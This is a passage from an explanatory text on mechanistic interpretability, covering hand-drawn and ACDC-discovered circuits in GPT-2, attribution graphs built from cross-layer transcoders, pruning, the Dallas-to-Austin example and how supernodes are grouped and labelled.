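2. **Duplicate Token Heads, at the second "John".** The key/value arrow comes from the first "John". The output adds a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
3. **Induction Heads, also at the second "John".** The key/value arrow comes from "went". The query for "John" matches the information that the Previous Token Heads left there. The output is another signal about the position of the first "John".
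4. **S-Inhibition Heads, at "to".** The key/value arrow comes from the second "John", where the signals from steps 2 and 3 have accumulated. The output arrow carries them to the last word.
5. **Name Mover Heads, at "to".** The query arrow brings in the output of the S-Inhibition Heads, which turns attention away from both mentions of John. The key/value arrow can then pick up "Mary", and the output arrow raises the logit of that name.

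The Negative Name Movers write to the same output with the opposite effect. The Backup Name Movers take over if the ordinary Name Movers stop working.

The redrawing adds the roles of the heads and the order in which information moves through the sentence. For example, the Previous Token Heads affect the last word only indirectly, because the Induction Heads attend to "went". The orange drawing can't show this because its nodes are layers and its edges don't distinguish queries from keys and values.

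#### What the arrows carry

Even a detailed arrow may not show what information is being sent. The S-Inhibition Heads could be sending the name "John", which would reduce the Name Movers' attention to that word, or the location of the first "John", which would reduce their attention to that position. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-Inhibition Heads with their output on altered sentences. Some of these sentences swapped the two names, and others put random names in the original positions.

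Both signals turned out to be present. With a random name but the correct position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the correct name but the positions swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple formula approximates all six combinations they tried:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if inverted. Name is 1 if the name signal is original, 0 if random and −1 if inverted. The position signal is therefore more than twice as important as the name signal, whereas a label such as "suppresses John" would suggest that the name matters more.

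If the model finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, as the diagram suggests, a second "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part in which John gives her something. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened in 0.4% of cases, so the longer prompt didn't cause the errors.

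This is decent evidence for the part of the diagram that detects duplicates, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without the diagram. On these prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary". The diagram has no arrow for that because the sentences used to draw it contain no such word.

#### What the redrawing leaves out

Path patching produced a number for every head at each step, but the arrows in the redrawn diagram don't include these numbers, so a reader can't tell which classes have large effects and which have small ones.

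The diagram also leaves out the MLP layers, though the model clearly needs them for this task. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between positions. They found that knocking out any one MLP layer after the first did little damage, but knocking out the first reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out all the later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

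Heads grouped in the same box can also behave differently. Of the eight Backup Name Movers, only four closely resemble the ordinary ones, and two others copy both names equally. The account of head 9.7 is inconsistent, since the main text seems to describe it as copying the second mention of the subject, while the appendix describes it as writing negatively.

Grouping heads into boxes makes some arrows look more specific than the experiments behind them. An arrow from the four S-Inhibition Heads to the three Name Movers stands for twelve possible connections between individual heads. Wang and colleagues patched each sender into the queries of all the Name Movers together, so they didn't measure the twelve separately. Some heads in the same box are also connected, since the output of later Name Movers depends on earlier ones. A diagram of classes can reasonably omit these details, but readers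 shouldn't treat every head-to-head connection it implies as a finding.

### Letting an algorithm choose the edges

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies a computational graph, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

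1. Start with the full graph, and put its nodes in order from output to input.
2. Take the first node and one of the edges leading into it. Replace the signal on that edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions now differ from the full model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
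4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other edges into the node, and then for every other node.

With G for the full model and H for the graph that remains at a given moment, the rule is to delete the edge from w to v if

D(G ‖ H without w→v) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

A deleted edge keeps carrying the corrupted signal in all later tests, so the damage can add up. The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion, but after n deletions it guarantees only that the total is below n × τ. With tens of thousands of edges, that limit is too loose to be useful, so the researcher still has to measure how well the finished graph performs.

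#### How the threshold sets the size of the picture

A higher threshold lets the algorithm delete more edges. On the indirect object task, a threshold of 0.0575 left nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' hand-drawn circuit. A threshold of 0.00398 left 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger graph included the Negative Name Movers, which the smaller one missed, but also several heads outside the hand-drawn circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The two graphs aren't strictly comparable, because the smaller one treats each head as one node while the larger one has separate nodes for each head's query, key and value.

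Neither picture is the one correct size, because the researcher chooses the threshold, and small effects appear or disappear as it changes. The caption should therefore state both the threshold and the measure it applies to, since a threshold of 0.01 means different things for a KL divergence and for a difference in probability.

Conmy and colleagues also draw their nine-head result in two ways. The first highlights the circuit in red inside a grey graph of the model. To keep it readable, they removed the edges between grey nodes more than two layers apart and 90% of the edges between grey and red nodes, so the red part looks like a much larger share of the connections than it is. The second shows only the recovered nodes, each with its number, and edge thickness is proportional to importance. It shows the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues' redrawing omits, but it has no boxes for classes.

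To compare ACDC's output with the hand-drawn circuit, Conmy and colleagues had to turn that circuit into a list of edges, 1,041 in total. They connected every head in one box to every head in the next, with separate entries for queries, keys and values, and added the MLP layers. They treated this list as the right answer in their tests, although they warn that circuits made by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

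#### Parts the algorithm can miss

ACDC tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. When it is set to keep the logit difference high, removing a Negative Name Mover looks like an improvement, and Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which ACDC kept these heads. Using KL divergence works better because it penalises any departure from the model's own predictions, but even then ACDC kept the heads only at very low thresholds.

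Redundant inputs are another problem. Suppose that x and y are each 0 or 1, and a node computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

Suppose a node outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. When both are 1, ACDC can delete the edge from x without changing the output. Deleting the edge from y as well would drop the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge, and the finished graph shows y as the only input. If ACDC had tested the edges in the other order, the graph would have shown only x. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with such a node, and ACDC recovered only one of the two inputs.

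### The greater-than circuit, by hand and by machine

A second task shows more clearly which work the algorithm saves and which it leaves to the researcher. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. Their main metric was the total probability of the two-digit years above the start year minus that of the rest. The model scored 81.7%.

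The corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally raises the logits of years after 32 will then raise those of years after 01, many of which are wrong. Path patching from the logits identified mainly the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11. An MLP layer can't take input from other positions, so other components must bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Patching the inputs of these four MLP layers identified seven attention heads that do this.

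Their diagram therefore needs MLP layers as nodes, unlike the diagram for Mary and John, and it needs edges between those layers. The score fell by 14% when Hanna and colleagues corrupted only what MLP 8 sends directly to the logits, and by 39% when they corrupted what it sends through the later MLP layers. For MLP 10, the direct route had the larger effect, at 56% compared with 16% for the indirect route. A diagram with a single arrow from each layer to the output would not show this difference.

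The researchers tested the finished circuit by sending normal signals only along its paths and signals from the corrupted prompts everywhere else, and the model scored 72.7%. When they instead sent the corrupted signals along the circuit's paths and normal signals everywhere else, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model mostly chose wrong years.

ACDC found a much smaller graph for this task, keeping 68 of about 32,000 edges (roughly 0.2%) when Conmy and colleagues ran it with the probability metric and a threshold of 0.01585. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, but that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC left out about three quarters of it. The exact proportion doesn't mean much, because the total of 262 depends on how Conmy and colleagues converted the original diagram. They simplified the many early connections that feed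 into the heads' queries, which would otherwise have made up more than half of the edges.

#### A selection without roles

The 68 edges form paths from the first MLP layer through attention heads in the middle layers to the late MLP layers. They identify parts worth studying but don't show how those parts process years or comparisons, so Hanna and colleagues worked out the roles with separate experiments. They multiplied each component's output by the matrix that produces the logits, which shows the tokens that the component promotes. The attention heads promote the start year itself. MLP 9 and MLP 10 promote all the years after it, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the next 50. MLP 8 has no such pattern, which fits with its mostly indirect effect.

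The edges alone wouldn't have been enough to infer these roles. Hanna and colleagues also tried prompts where the correct answer is a smaller number, such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". The model used the same circuit and wrongly predicted later years. The task a researcher chose the prompts for is therefore an unreliable label for the components the search returns.

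A single node can also have more than one role. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Earlier researchers had found that head 1.4 of this model has different roles at two positions in the text. ACDC's graph had one node for the head at all positions, so its output couldn't show the two roles separately. Splitting the nodes by position would have solved the problem, but the search would have taken much longer.

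Researchers did split the graph by position when they used ACDC to study another task, how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the resulting graph, the node with the most incoming edges was, unexpectedly, MLP 7 at the word "is". They then looked at where the selected heads attend in a normal run, and used path patching to test the route through "is". They needed these checks to describe how information about the name reaches the pronoun.

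## Drawing the graph behind one output

Researchers found the circuit for Mary and John using hundreds of sentences built on the same templates. That method needs a task with a known right answer and a way to generate altered sentences, and researchers have neither for most of what people type into a language model. An attribution graph needs only one prompt. It shows which features were active while the model processed the prompt and how they contributed to the next token. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the version most researchers now use.

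An earlier method, the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues (2025), already used features as nodes but averaged their importance over a dataset. As Arora and colleagues describe it, the researcher collects pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tracks the logit difference between "are" and "is". The score of a feature v is

score(v) = average over pairs of [(v(x) − v(x′)) × g]

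where v(x) and v(x′) are its activations on the two inputs, and g is the average gradient of the logit difference as the activation moves from one value to the other. The features with the highest scores form the circuit.

Averaging favours features that matter in most of the sentences. A feature that adds 3 to the logit difference in one sentence out of 300, and nothing in the others, averages 0.01 and would probably not be drawn. An attribution graph for that one sentence would show the feature's full effect, but would give no information about the other 299.

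### Replacing the MLP layers

The MLP layers are the main obstacle to drawing a graph of features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that a feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing one feature's effect through an MLP layer would mean tracing it through all of those neurons.

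A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, so an MLP layer still lies between its features and the next ones. A transcoder replaces that layer by learning to predict the layer's output from its input. Its training penalizes active features so that only a few are active on any token.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

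a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ · a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ · a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

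Replacing all the MLP outputs with these estimates gives a replacement model that runs on its own. The 18-layer model's replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, small errors in early layers grow in later ones, and a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't be used to explain a particular answer.

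### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version for each prompt, the local replacement model. Goodfire, an interpretability company that replicated the method, describes the difference simply: the full version uses the transcoder's outputs, and the local version adds the reconstruction error back so that the original MLP outputs are preserved. The procedure is:

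1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (the proportions in which each head mixes information from different positions) and the numbers that the normalisation steps divide by.
2. Feed the recorded residual stream to the transcoder to find the active features.
3. At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's estimate from the real MLP output. The remainder becomes an error node.
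4. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation values at what they were in step 1.
5. Compute the attribution from every active feature, error node and token to every later feature and to the output.

If an MLP layer writes 2.0 in some direction and the active features account for 1.7, the error node supplies the other 0.3. With all the error nodes in place, the activations and logits match the original model's exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because a transcoder with useless features and very large error nodes would match too.

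The finished graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, features, error nodes and possible output tokens. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refuses a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what set off the refusal.

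#### What goes into an arrow

Steps 3 and 4 make the attributions exact. With the MLP layers replaced and the attention patterns fixed, the signal from one feature to another passes only through additions and multiplications by constants. Ge, Zhu and colleagues also combined transcoders with fixed attention in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They stress that the resulting graph is strictly linear without approximating any nonlinear function.

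An arrow's value is the source's activation times a weight. This weight is the sum of the weights along every direct route from the source to the target, through the residual stream and through attention heads. In an invented example, a feature has activation 4 at the word "Dallas", and a head at the last word puts 0.5 of its attention on "Dallas". If the head put all its attention there, each unit of the feature's activation would add 0.3 to the target's sum. The weight along this route is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the route's attribution is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

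The routes in an arrow don't pass through other features, which have their own arrows. But an arrow from a cross-layer feature combines what the feature writes at several layers, so it may not correspond to any single step in the original model.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The work of computing them grows in proportion to the number of active features. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and compute inputs only for the nodes found to be most influential so far.

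### Pruning the graph

Keeping only the largest arrows into the output would remove features that act through other features. The pruning method therefore counts indirect influence as well:

1. Take the absolute value of every attribution. Divide the values into each node by their total, so that its incoming shares add up to 1. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
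2. Multiply the shares along each path, and add up the results for all paths between each pair of nodes.
3. Read off each node's influence on the output. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, average over them, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default.
5. Give each remaining arrow a score, its share multiplied by its target's influence. Keep the top arrows in the same way, up to about 98%.

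The sum over paths in step 2 is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains direct connections, A² contains paths of two steps, and so on. The series ends because all arrows point forward through the network.

Suppose an output gets 0.75 of its input from feature f1 and 0.25 from f2. Feature f1 gets half its input from f3 and half from f4, and f2 gets all of its input from f3. This example leaves out the tokens that activate f3 and f4 to keep the arithmetic short.

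| Feature | Calculation | Influence | Share of total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| f3 | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 | 0.625 | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| f4 | 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.375 | 18.75% | 87.5% |
| f2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 100% |

Both f3 and f4 rank above f2, although neither has an arrow to the output. The running share passes 80% at f4, so an 80% cut removes only f2 if the program keeps the feature that crosses the threshold, and removes both f2 and f4 if it doesn't. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published keeps a node only if the running share is still at or below the threshold, so it would remove both. However, it keeps the arrow that crosses the threshold.

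Removing f4 from this graph leaves a single chain from f3 to f1 to the output, although removing one node from a graph with thousands would hardly matter. The program also recalculates the shares before it prunes the arrows, so f1 would appear to get all its input from f3.

Keeping 80% of the total influence is different from explaining 80% of the output, and Ameisen and colleagues call the second interpretation very rough. A path that runs through two features counts once for each, so the influences in the table add up to 2. Using absolute values also hides cancellation. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, their shares are 5/9 and 4/9, even though the net input is only 1.

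Some evidence suggests that the ranking is useful. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence predicted these changes better than its direct arrow to the output did, and both predicted them better than its activation.

#### How much pruning removes

With the default settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues put the loss at about 20% of the behaviour explained. They also show what different thresholds do to the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of a fictional organisation:

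| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors. It involves no ablation, so it differs from the completeness of a circuit like the one for Mary and John. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% removes about three quarters of the nodes and reduces the score by 0.17. Lowering it from 80% to 70% removes half of the remaining nodes and reduces the score by another 0.12.

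Ameisen and colleagues chose their default thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. As with ACDC, the caption should state the thresholds, and here it should also give the pruned graph's completeness score.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The standard layout puts the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the layers above them, with the output at the top. Each feature goes in the column of the token where it was active and the row of the layer it reads from. A feature active at two tokens appears twice. A reader can then follow information upwards through the layers and sideways across the prompt.

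### The Dallas graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas before it names the capital, or whether it has just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

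The prompt has about ten tokens. With an average of 235 active features per token, the raw graph probably contains more than 2,000 features, and the pruned graph probably has a few hundred nodes. The published figure has six main groups, called supernodes, labelled "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues made these groups by hand after looking at text examples for the features.

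One path in the figure leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to "say Austin". Another leads from "capital" to "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The "say" groups contain features that raise the scores of particular output tokens. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take the two steps, but they also found evidence of a shortcut operating alongside them.

#### Steering tests

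The arrows describe the replacement model, so the figure is a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in Claude itself and measured the effect on the other groups and the output. They fixed the groups and labels before seeing the results.

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model named other state capitals.
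- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas".
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The figure beside the graph shows each group's remaining activation as a percentage of its original value, so readers can compare each arrow with the change that followed.

They also drew a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited "Texas" and activated "California". The model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain why swapping the state features produced California's capital. But it doesn't measure how much that link contributes when the features are left unchanged.

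The same swap worked with places that aren't US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic. The researchers hold the altered MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Before this layer, only the direct effects of the change can appear, and these necessarily match the graph's arrows. A drop in "Texas" after someone inhibits "Dallas" may therefore be weak evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

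The researchers also choose how strong to make the intervention. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so they usually set each feature to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. These tests are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

#### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of their prompts. They don't define the phrase or say how many prompts they tried, so the figure is their impression rather than a measured success rate. The published examples all come from that quarter. They say that even in these examples, their findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

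Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations later compared their replications on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. In this joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, also activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features, with shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. The pattern in the Dallas diagram therefore doesn't seem to be unique to one model.

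They describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", meaning records of a single run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In Goodfire's study of the greater-than task in GPT-2, for example, one important feature for a war that began in 1711 activates only when the year ends in a number close to 11. It promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones. Another feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The hand-drawn circuit in the previous section contains no such features, because it covers many start years and its nodes are whole layers and heads.

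### What frozen attention hides

In the invented arrow from "Dallas", the head gave that word a proportion of 0.5. With a proportion of 0.1, the attribution would have been 0.12 instead of 0.6. The graph uses this proportion but doesn't show how the head arrived at it. Features at other words may have caused the head to attend to "Dallas", but the graph leaves out that effect.

Sometimes the choice of where to attend is most of what a reader wants explained. Ameisen and colleagues use this prompt:

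"I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt"

When "Aunt" appears again, the model predicts "Sally". Induction heads, described in the previous section, find the earlier "Aunt" and attend to the word after it. In the attribution graph, arrows run from the first "Sally" straight to the output. They show that the model copied the name but don't explain why it chose that word, which older methods could already do.

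A multiple-choice question is a harder case. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces its answer, "B", back to a feature that activates on tokens after "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues investigated this separately and found three features that seem to mark the correct option. Interventions showed that these features are crucial to the answer. The researchers suspect that the last token attends to whichever option is marked, but say that this involves a lot of guesswork.

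A missing arrow can be misleading for the same reason. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it mainly affects where the heads attend. Their steering tests wouldn't reveal this effect, because those tests also hold the attention patterns at their original values.

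#### Adding attention to the graph

A head's attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key. If several features make up the query and several others make up the key, the score can be split into one term for each pair:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of q_i × k_j × w_ij

Here q_i is the activation of a feature at the position that is attending, k_j is the activation of a feature at the position it might attend to, and w_ij is a weight from the head. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of pairs, since with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for those two positions. Each term also belongs to two features, so an ordinary arrow between two nodes can't represent it.

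Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed this general approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They explained attention patterns by interactions between features and added this information to attribution graphs.

It can also be hard to tell which attention heads carried the signal in an arrow. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make most of its attention connections inactive, then compares this sparse model with the ordinary one on ten pruned attribution graphs. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of it, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. This makes it easier to label an arrow with the heads behind it, but the labels describe the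 retrained model and don't explain why a head attended where it did.

A third approach replaces the attention layers too. He, Wang and colleagues designed the substitute, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), to split attention layers into parts that people can understand separately (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, 2026). One reason to do this is that attention heads can make poor nodes, since a single behaviour may be spread over several of them.

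The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders to build what they call complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate such graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Neuronpedia has also published a new version of the Dallas graph with these triangles. These graphs can show the attention unit that moved information between features at different words, where the Anthropic figure has only an arrow. The different shapes are a good convention because readers would otherwise easily mistake an attention unit for another feature.

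These graphs depend on a second learned substitute, which can also be wrong. Anyone who draws such a graph needs to check the features and confirm that the attention units behave like the original heads.

### Cross-layer features, single-layer features or neurons

The choice of nodes changes the shape of the graph. Suppose a model recognises Copenhagen in an early layer and strengthens this signal in several later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) explains that single-layer transcoders tend to learn a new Copenhagen feature at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one feature that writes to all of them.

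Ameisen and colleagues saw this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The single-layer graph had a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. For a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to break them. But they can leave out part of the computation. In the single-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

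The two types also differ in how much influence passes through error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that avoids error nodes. On one prompt, the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the single-layer graph 0.37. Their completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. The replacement score is stricter because it excludes any path that contains even one error node.

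In the joint review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues compared single-layer and cross-layer transcoders with roughly the same number of parameters on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, but not dramatically. The review also recommends training transcoders with about 5 to 10 times more active features than the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. Relying on training or pruning alone gave worse graphs.

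Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They estimate about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with a transcoder that has more features and is trained on more text.

#### Neurons as nodes

Raw MLP neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so a graph of them has no MLP error nodes. But Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than either type of transcoder. For the comparison, they set every neuron below a certain activation to zero.

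Arora and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison would apply the tracing method directly to all the neurons. They did this in Llama 3.1 8B, using a form of attribution that, like the one above, holds the nonlinear steps fixed for the prompt. On the subject-verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues, about 200 neurons were enough to nearly match the full model's logit difference, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

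The result depends on which values are measured. Earlier work used the MLP layer's output, after a final matrix has mixed the neurons' activations. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons are natural units in a way that single numbers in the output aren't.

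This is compatible with what Ameisen and colleagues found, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders, and measured circuit size rather than how easily people can interpret the nodes. A circuit with few neurons can also have very many arrows. When Arora and colleagues pruned the arrows as well, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% of the full model's performance, which is too many for anyone to read in a drawing.

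They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same Llama model. The method selected 257 neurons, each with an attribution of at least 0.5% of the total for the top five output tokens. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Claude. The match is interesting because the model and the kind of node were different. But the researchers knew the earlier diagram and chose neurons with clear descriptions, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. They had also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

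Steering further supports the result. Changing each of the six groups except "state" altered the model's top answer as expected. Weakening "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Arora and colleagues then tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. For most, adjusting this neuron alone could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

If a good cross-layer transcoder already exists for the model, it is probably the best choice for a new diagram. If not, neurons are a reasonable place to start, as long as the author has a plan for grouping several hundred of them. Arora and colleagues say their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

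### Exploring the graph instead of printing it

The printed Dallas figure shows six groups of features that someone else chose, and a reader needs the original graph to judge those choices. Lindsey and colleagues published interactive versions of their graphs alongside the simplified figures. Clicking on a feature shows examples of text that activate it, the tokens it promotes and its connections. A reader who doubts the label "Texas" can look at each feature in that group, or select different nodes and group them differently.

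Outsiders can go no further than this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. For open models, they can use *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025). It computes a graph for a new prompt, opens it in a browser where users can view and annotate it, and lets them set features to any value and see how the output changes.

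A reader of the Dallas example could therefore replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", check whether "California" features appear, and then try to swap the features for the two states. They could also change the pruning threshold to see whether a missing connection was absent from the raw graph or was pruned because it was too small.

Neuronpedia offers the same kind of graph on a website, with no software to install. According to the joint review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time it was published. When Anthropic announced the open tools, it also provided graphs that its researchers hadn't yet analysed. These are useful for practice because readers have to work out what the features mean without first seeing the researchers' labels.

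A graph from these tools may not be directly comparable with a published one. The first release of *circuit-tracer* used single-layer transcoders, and later versions added support for cross-layer ones. If someone's own Dallas graph has a longer path than the published graph, the difference could therefore come from the type of transcoder rather than the model.

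## Grouping and naming the nodes

Even a pruned attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes, and each feature is identified only by a number. To turn the graph into a diagram, someone has to decide which features belong together, merge them into supernodes and label each one. Lindsey and colleagues did this by hand for the Dallas graph, much as Wang and colleagues had sorted attention heads into classes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports, citing Lindsey and colleagues, that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, annotating a thousand graphs would take one person roughly six months to a year.

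### What researchers look at

Researchers base most labels on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, with the activating words highlighted, and on the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They also consider where the feature is active in the prompt and which other nodes it connects to.

The table lists some features that were active when Gemma-2-2B read "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model wrote the labels, and Patel and colleagues compared them with the evidence.

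| Texts that activate the feature | Tokens it promotes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Texas and places in Texas | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" | Texas (state) |
| "Capital" in texts about loans and markets | None listed | capital (economics) |
| Short words such as "in" and "from" before a place name | "Washington", "Beijing", "Canberra" | say capital city |
| State names and state officials | "governor" | say "governor" |

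The first feature is easy to place, but the attributions don't determine how to handle the second and fourth. The second responds to the right word with the wrong meaning, so merging it with the features for capital cities would hide that difference, and leaving it out would remove an active node. The fourth could join a "state" group, stand alone or be left out of the diagram.

### What the label "Texas" claims

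The raw graph contains each feature's number, layer, token position and activation, along with its connections. The word "Texas" appears in neither the graph nor the prompt. A researcher who labels a supernode "Texas" is claiming that its features represent the state, that they play the same role in this prompt, and that whatever else they respond to doesn't matter here.

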